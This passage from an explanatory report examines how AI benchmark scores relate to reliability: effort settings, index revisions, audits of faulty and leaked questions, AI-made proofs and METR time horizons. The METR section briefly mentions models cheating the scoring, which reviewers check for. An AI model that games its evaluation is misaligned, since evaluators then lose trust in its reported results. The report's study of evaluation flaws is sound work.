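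The token counts also depend on the companies that sell the models. Artificial Analysis uses the counts that providers report, including reasoning tokens whose text the customer never sees, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. In 2025, Nous Research found that separate figures for reasoning tokens were often unreliable. Some were higher than the total for the whole response, so Nous relied mainly on the total output tokens billed.

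### New models that use more tokens, and fewer

If higher scores came only from longer reasoning, each new model would need more tokens than its predecessor. The table compares four recent releases with their predecessors, each at its highest effort setting. The gains were measured on different versions of the index.

| New model | Previous model | Gain in AA Index | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
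| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 4 points | About 70% more |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 4 points | About 10% to 30% more |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 points | About a third fewer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 5 points | Fewer, by an unstated amount |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is an estimate. Its prices were 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's for every type of token, but it cost only about 1.6 times as much per task, so it must have used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by price. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the gain for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says that model needs fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

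Longer reasoning can't explain the last two gains. It may explain much of Claude Fable 5.1's gain, though probably not all. At extra-high effort, that model cost $2.72 per task and scored 65, three points more than Claude Fable 5, which cost $3.14. However, Anthropic had cut its price for cached input, the text a model has already processed and can reuse, so the lower cost doesn't prove the model did less work.

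A model can write more tokens than its predecessor and still cost less to run. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol wrote more tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task ($0.72 instead of $1.05). Cheaper cached input again explains some of the difference.

GPT-6 Astra's shorter work may have lowered its rating on GDPval-AA, the test of office work in which LLM judges choose between submissions. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was rated about 45 Elo points lower. Its work may have been less thorough, or the judges may have preferred longer documents.

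### Comparisons at the same budget

The fairest way to tell whether a model is better or just runs longer is to compare models at the same budget. Artificial Analysis comes close to this by plotting each model's score against the tokens it uses at every effort setting. In September, no other model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra with as few tokens, at any of Astra's five settings. The same was true of cost. An OpenAI customer switching from GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore spend the same amount per task and expect a score at least as high, which is good evidence that the model itself had improved.

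The evidence for Claude Fable 5.1 is weaker. Artificial Analysis found that at least one Fable 5.1 setting matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on both score and token use. This shows that the newer model was no worse at the same token budget, but not how much better it was.

These comparisons don't give every model the same token limit, because the number of tokens written at a given setting depends on the model. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A large model does more computation per token than a small one, so two models that write 20,000 tokens each may use very different amounts.

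Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an Artificial Analysis talk, reports that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. Rising scores are therefore not just a result of rising spending. But more efficient computers, among other things, also lower the cost, so the decline doesn't show how many fewer tokens the models need.

GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent example, matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, or roughly $0.94. Its prices for ordinary input and output are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and its price for cached input is a tenth. Lower prices therefore account for most of the saving, and possibly all of it, so the saving doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Sol reasons more efficiently.

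### When extra reasoning doesn't help

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. Accuracy rose in 15 and stayed the same or fell in the other 21. The claim in the paper's abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is an overstatement, because those 21 include ties.

The result also doesn't show that extra reasoning is harmful on average. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time. On six of the nine benchmarks, models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

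The test covered only four models, all from 2025. For the three Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues compared no extended reasoning with a budget of 4,096 tokens, which is little more than DeepSeek R1 used on the apple problem. They tested the fourth, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low and high effort. The results show that more reasoning doesn't always help, but they are weak evidence about current models at max effort.

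Agents also fail because of problems that more thought can't fix. On three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. An agent might get around some of these obstacles, but not all of them.

Spending more in other ways didn't reliably raise accuracy either. On a test of using websites, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 to run and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

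Extra reasoning also helps less when a model has misread a picture, which fits the small gains that Kelly and colleagues found on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam. If a model counts three mugs without steam when there are four, it can reason carefully from that number and still give the wrong answer.

### Effort and consistency

A higher score at max effort doesn't show whether a model has become more consistent. Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. At low effort, a model always solves 60 of them, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 20. Extra reasoning could raise its pass@1 from 70% to 80% in two quite different ways:

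| | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 70% | 61% |
| Higher effort: the 20 half-solved tasks become certain | 80% | 80% |
| Higher effort: the 20 unsolved tasks become half-solved | 80% | 63% |

The AA Index would go up by the same amount in both cases, but the model would become much more dependable only in the first. In the second, it could do more kinds of task, but users could rely on it for hardly any more of them than before.

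Kelly and colleagues examined how far extra reasoning closes the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, and found weak gains on visual questions. No published study appears to report pass^k at several effort settings for office projects or long coding tasks. Artificial Analysis already runs five of its tests several times, so it could publish pass^k for each setting without designing a new test.

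### Which setting should represent a model

There is a good case for treating extra computation as a real source of ability. With it, the model solves more tasks on tests that a program checks, and any customer can buy the same setting. People also do better with more time, and we usually still credit an engineer who took a week to find a fault.

A score at max effort may not reflect the performance a typical user gets. GPT-6 Astra runs at medium effort unless the customer changes the setting, and it scores 52 at medium compared with the headline 57 at max. That five-point difference is as large as the gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5 also defaults to a setting below its maximum, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

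Max effort is too slow for some uses. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took about six seconds to begin its answer at medium effort and 200 seconds at max. Someone asking a chatbot about a recipe is unlikely to wait that long, though a company running an overnight analysis may not mind.

The top setting has also changed over time. When GPT-5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported its best score at "high" effort. GPT-6 Astra has two settings above "high", which add two points to its headline score. "High" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models, but the best scores can rise from one model to the next partly because companies have added more expensive settings.

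The score at max effort is a fair measure of what a model can do. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the score at the setting they will use is much more relevant, and Artificial Analysis publishes that too. Ranking every model at its default setting wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a company could raise its score just by changing the default.

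## Audits of benchmarks: saturation, faulty questions and leaked answers

A faulty test gives misleading scores even when the models are run carefully. Audits have found faults in roughly a sixth to a third of the tasks on several well-known benchmarks, including some that experts had already checked. Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so taking a few points off every model's score would not correct for them. Repairing a test usually changes the models' scores much more than their ranking, but replacing it with a test of a different kind of work can change both.

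### How each fault distorts a score

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them, and further gains hardly show. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, had a 6% weight in the AA Index in June 2026. A model that halved its GPQA failure rate from 4% to 2% would have gained only 0.12 index points. The ECI's formula allows for scores flattening near the top, but it can't recover differences that a test no longer measures.

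Faulty questions can lower a score when an error in the answer key causes right answers to be marked wrong, or raise it when careless checking lets bad work pass. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores.

The same faults also distort measures of consistency:

| Problem | Effect on pass@1 | Effect on pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Hides further gains | Hides them later, because pass^4 takes longer to reach 100% |
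| Wrong answer key or impossible task | Too low | Too low by a similar amount, for a strong model |
| Check that fails good work at random | Too low | Much too low |
| Check that passes bad work | Too high | Too high |
| Contamination | Too high | Too high |

If a check fails 5% of good submissions at random, a perfect model has a pass@1 of 95% but a pass^4 of only 81%, so it looks inconsistent though the check is at fault. Contamination has the opposite effect. A model that has memorised an answer will probably give it every time, so it looks dependable on that question but may not be dependable on a new one.

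A benchmark with faulty questions also can't confirm very low failure rates. If the answer key is wrong on one question in 50, a perfect model scores 98%. To check whether an agent meets the Princeton researchers' minimum of 99.9% for unsupervised high-stakes work, a test would need fewer than one faulty question in 1,000. None of the audits below found a benchmark with an error rate close to that low.

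### How the AA Index replaced its tests

Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by changing the tests in its index. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had ten tests. Thirteen months later, version 5.0 kept none of them unchanged and included successors to only two, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench.

| Version | Tests removed or replaced | Tests added | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | Saturation |
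| 4.1 (June) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Saturation of IFBench; harder, more realistic agent tasks |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | Saturation; more private test sets |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Less saturation; more private tasks |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | None in the version history |

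Version 5.0.1, in November, kept the same tests but regraded the CritPt v2 physics problems after their authors made the grading more robust.

The January change lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests that models had nearly mastered with harder ones, not because the models had become worse. The company held back later updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. When it announced version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), it said models were now improving too fast for it to wait for version 5.

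This policy keeps the index useful for separating the best models, but it removes tasks that models already do well. IFBench, for example, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word an exact number of times. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench and GPQA and publishes the results separately, but neither affects the index. Models could become highly dependable at everyday tasks without the index showing it. A score of 50 or 60 mostly reflects how they do on tasks chosen because models still fail many of them.

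### One model, several scores

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took first place on version 4.0 of its index in May 2026, with 61.4 points. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1. Although neither model had changed, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the new version, and GPT-5.5 fell from about 60 to 55.

Comparing headline scores from different months can hide real progress or suggest a false decline. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61, almost the same as Opus 4.8 had scored in May, but Opus 5 led by five points on version 4.1 of the benchmark, which both models had taken. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its launch in September, 53 on version 4.3 and 49 on version 5.0, all at max effort. A reader who saw only these figures might think the model had become much worse in two months.

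A model's score on the same questions can change when a different model grades the answers. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR (questions about long documents) and AA-Omniscience, in place of the three models that had graded them before. The company chose it because it agreed closely with human judgement. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points and Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63.

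The graders may not account for all of this change. The same update introduced new task versions in τ³-Banking, a test of customer service at a bank, and fixed a grading error that affected agents that had recovered from a mistake. The four affected tests made up 44% of the index, so Muse Spark 1.2 must have gained about six percentage points on them on average. Its gain on the whole index was larger than the one-point lead Opus 5 held over Claude Fable 5 in July.

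Other repairs have had similarly small effects on the index. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for 16 of the 100 questions in AA-LCR. If all 16 keys had rejected right answers, they would have lowered a perfect model's score by 16 percentage points on that test but by only about one point on the index, because the test's weight was 6%. The company also raised the time limit for checking programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds, because correct programs that ran slowly had been failing.

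### Coding tests with hidden requirements

SWE-bench gives a model a problem reported in real open-source software, then runs automated tests on its fix. The original version, from 2023, had many faults. Some tasks were too vague, and some tests rejected good fixes because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading AI developers later reported scores on it.

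OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced the benchmark's retirement in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

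They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests looked for a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. A correct fix with a different name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs, and they checked all three.
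- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so it isn't an estimate of the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Their tests are unlikely to be too strict, because o3 passed them consistently, but some could be too lenient.

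GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These added 6.2 percentage points to its score, so the faulty tasks did not set a firm limit on scores. On one of them, the tests required a detail that the task had left out, and the model's reasoning included that detail from the software's later release notes, so the task had become a test of whether the model had seen the answer.

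OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that five engineers reviewed each suspicious task in the public part of that benchmark, and that about 30% of the tasks turned out to be broken. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

These two figures imply that models pass some faulty tasks, so the faults don't only hold scores down. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%. At least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must therefore have come from broken tasks, either because the tests accepted bad fixes or because the model met unstated requirements. Some of the rise from 23.3% was surely real progress, but the published score doesn't show how much.

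### Exam questions with wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*).

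The way the exam's makers chose questions probably contributed to this. They kept questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly, and a model is marked wrong on any question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and make a mistake in 50 of the answers. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the exam keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The selection alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Humanity's First Exam, whose questions were chosen in a similar way, faced the same risk.

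Both exams used AI models to help choose their questions, which can also make those models' scores unfairly low. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against comparing the models used for Humanity's Last Exam, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with other models on that exam.

The exam's makers have revised it more than once. Scale Labs, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, says it replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. HLE-Diamond, the version now in the AA Index, is a more extensive revision. Its makers refined the original questions with help from researchers in the relevant fields, producing a set of 1,000. Every ten wrong answer keys that remain would lower a perfect model's score by one percentage point on the exam and 0.1 points on the index.

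The old exam made up 12% of the index in June. If the error rate in chemistry and biology had applied to every subject, which it may not have, wrong answer keys would have lowered a perfect model's index score by 3.6 points. By early December the best model scored 65 on the index, so such errors can explain only a small part of the 35 points it missed.

Specialists can also badly underestimate the number of mistakes in their own test. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished maths problems, from undergraduate to research level. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI judged most of these flags valid in *FrontierMath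 Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI said it would publish new scores on a corrected set after people had checked every problem.

The higher error rate undermines Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that about 20% of the problems were sound but beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI had estimated that those models could solve at most 70% of the problems, and attributed another 10% to errors. If a third of the problems were faulty, errors alone could account for everything the models couldn't solve.

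### Leaked answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, and companies train models on the same projects. To test whether training had included the tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce specific details of some tasks or their official fixes.

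This is strong evidence that models were exposed to the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve a task they had seen, but didn't publish how much more likely. Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because well-known software problems may be both easier to solve and more common in training data.

The same difficulty applies to a study of two older programming tests that Ganhotra describes. Models did better on the questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap probably reflects legitimate learning, since human programmers also do better on problems like those they have practised.

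Developers now sometimes warn about contamination in their announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic said in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra complains that the companies report the scores anyway. These warnings help, but readers can't use them to adjust a score unless the developer also reports the result without the flagged tasks.

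An agent with web access may be able to look up an answer during the test instead of remembering it. The Princeton researchers closed three routes their agents could use to reach GAIA's answers, and the results barely changed. A leak therefore doesn't prove that a score is badly wrong, and the only way to tell is to close the leak and rerun the test. AA-Briefcase avoids this problem by giving agents no internet access.

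### Sound questions that test the wrong thing

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and no leaked answers but still not measure what its name suggests. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. A test called "reasoning", for example, lacks construct validity if models can score well by recalling similar problems.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this problem, with 29 experts examining 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

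That figure counts every benchmark equally, regardless of how many people use it, so it doesn't describe the tests in the AA Index or the ECI. The point about definitions still applies to both. Neither is presented as a measure of reliability, and a rising score is evidence about reliability only if someone shows that the two are connected.

### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they drove progress despite their faults because rankings carry over between tests better than scores do. Good evidence for this explanation comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used the original method to build a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that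 helped start the current period of AI research in 2012. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

The AA Index shows much the same pattern between version 4.1 in July and version 4.3 in September. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
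| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

Between versions, the company changed graders, corrected answer keys, replaced several tests and altered the weights. All four models lost at least ten points and kept their ranks, but the gap between first and last grew from four points to seven. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also grew, from four points on version 4.2 to six on version 4.3. So a buyer would have got the same ranking from either version, but a different estimate of how much better one model was than another.

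Model rankings stay the same when a fault affects every model in roughly the same way. All strong models lose the same point when an answer key is wrong, and every company's score rises if they all train on the same public software. Rankings are more likely to change when only one developer has trained on the questions, or when the test starts to measure different work.

Version 5.0 of the AA Index did the latter. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 and level with it on version 4.3. At max effort, Fable 5.1 then scored 49 on version 5.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on version 5.0.1. Versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 differed only in the grading of one test with a 10% weight, which is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap. The more likely cause is the choice of tests, since two new ones, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, made up 30% of the index. The order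 of two closely matched models can therefore depend on which tests the company includes.

To reduce the effect of unequal preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). This is practical for models that anyone can download and retrain, but harder for the leading commercial models, whose developers control how they are trained.

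A stable ranking is also only partial evidence of reliability. If a correction lowers every model's score but leaves the ranking unchanged, the top model still fails more often than its users thought. Somebody deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know its failure rate, which is the figure that faulty questions and leaked answers distort most.

### Private tests and published audits

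Artificial Analysis has responded to leaks by keeping more of its index private. Tests with private tasks or answers made up about 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. The four such tests in version 4.3 were AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, AutomationBench-AA and CritPt, and they or their successors still make up 45% of the weight in version 5.0.1.

Keeping benchmark questions private makes them much harder to train on, but it doesn't make them correct. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and about a third still had apparent errors. Secrecy may even make errors last longer, because outsiders can't check the questions. By contrast, the engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could read every task and test.

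A private test also isn't completely secret once a company's model has taken it. Artificial Analysis runs most commercial models through the companies' own services, so a developer could in principle store the questions and train on them later. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. One way to do this is to run the model on sealed hardware that neither side can inspect. The questions could still be faulty, so someone independent has to check them first.

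Ganhotra proposes that no leaderboard should publish a score without an audit trail. The trail would list the results of any manual review, the requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, and the steps taken against leaks. It would also include a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI published its overall findings about SWE-Bench Pro but didn't identify the broken tasks, so others can't recalculate old scores with those tasks excluded.

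The second score would be the most useful part and would take little extra work. For SWE-bench Verified, a developer would report one result on all 500 tasks and another on the 418 in which OpenAI's audit found no fault. If a new model gained six points on the full set but only one on the 418, most of its gain would have come from the faulty tasks.

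## Results in research and everyday work

Newer models also do more than older ones outside benchmarks. AI has helped settle dozens of open mathematical problems this year, and agents at OpenAI complete about twice as large a share of two-to-four-hour research tasks as they did in March. The evidence that they are reliable is weaker. Those agents still fail more than half of these tasks, and most of the figures come from the companies that build the models.

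### Proofs of open problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in science.

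When a computer checks the proof of a result like this, the author, human or AI, writes every step in a formal language. A program such as Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones, so wordiness can't get it accepted. The answers also couldn't have leaked in advance, because nobody had them.

Such proofs show what a model can do at its best but don't show how often it fails. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The proof checker rejects the 495 or so failures, and mathematicians see only a correct proof. The failures matter little to them because they need only one proof. But if a company gave the same model work that no program can check, it would have to find the 495 or so failures itself.

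A large release by OpenAI on 6 October shows how many attempts lay behind a model's successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and that the model produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate.

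The other 58%, about 216 results, are a better test of reliability because no program had checked every step. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. If all 17 were in this group, about 8% of its results were withdrawn or revised within a day, including 1.4% that were withdrawn.

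That would be a respectable record for new mathematics, where Leech and colleagues say repairs are normal. But it includes only the mistakes people found quickly, in papers OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many convincing but wrong proofs the model wrote while producing these results, or whether it wrote fewer than its predecessor would have.

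### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give their agents a more ordinary mix of work. In November the company published success rates for these tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Fall in failure rate |
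|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates for 1 August to 18 October of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are estimates, and AI made many of the judgements behind them. In an earlier September report with the same main title, OpenAI explained that an AI agent classified researchers' requests as successes or failures. The company sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would take and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. It used an updated method for the November comparison.

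Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible, but it probably hides some errors. A crash in a training run that an agent is watching is soon obvious, but a subtle mistake in its analysis of an experiment may go unnoticed for months. Until someone notices the mistake, the task may be counted as a success or left out. The method is therefore better at catching obvious failures than the subtle errors that make a tool hard to trust.

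In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who monitors the agent can get much more out of it than the figure for unaided work suggests, but can't leave it to work alone.

### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better models. The effect could be large. For example, if agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing serving code, and researchers delegate nothing else, increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of the work would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

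Researchers used agents much more for monitoring between January and August, according to the September report. But they also handed over longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate. The published rise could therefore overstate or understate the real improvement. OpenAI could find out which by giving the current agents a sample of tasks from March.

Other companies' measures have similar problems and aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI development work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself. A model could lead much more of the work without making fewer mistakes.

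How much an outside check helps depends on what the company allows. METR, which measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

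### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR avoids the problem of changing requests by giving every model the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and examined how models' success varied with the time people had needed. The current set has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

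METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For an invented model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, it gives:

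| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds |

A model that can often do two days' work may therefore be safe to leave unsupervised only on very short tasks, if the curve holds that far, but nobody knows whether it does. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few flawed tasks could distort the result.

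The horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. In the formula, this means β stays about the same from one model to the next while h grows.

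Growth in time horizons is evidence that models are becoming more dependable on tasks of a fixed length. When the invented model's 50% horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours, its failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from 8% to 5%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. "Reliability" here seems to mean that models make fewer fatal mistakes during a long task. This would also help make results more consistent from one run to the next, though consistency is a separate property.

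The original study put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, at about 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

The test's tasks have since become too short to measure the most capable models reliably. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. It had already enlarged the set of tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). So the long-term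 trend doesn't seem to depend much on which software tasks are used, but the newest, highest values are uncertain.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They add in the full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### Shorter horizons on real work

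The writer Ramez Naam thinks that horizons measured on METR's tasks are weak evidence about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses ECI values to estimate leading models' 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours for 1 September. Naam's estimates from the companies' own data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. When Naam compared the same models in both estimates, the gap fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

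OpenAI's published success rates support the short figure. METR's curve, drawn through the two points that OpenAI gives for each month, produces these rough horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

By this calculation, the two horizons grew at different rates. OpenAI's agents now complete many more tasks that would take a person a few hours, but the length of the tasks a researcher can hand over with 80% confidence has barely changed. The Princeton researchers would expect this if reliability lags behind capability.

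The 80% row is less trustworthy than the 50% row. It is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, and the mix of tasks changed between the two months. Naam also found slow growth at 80% between June and October, but used the same company's data.

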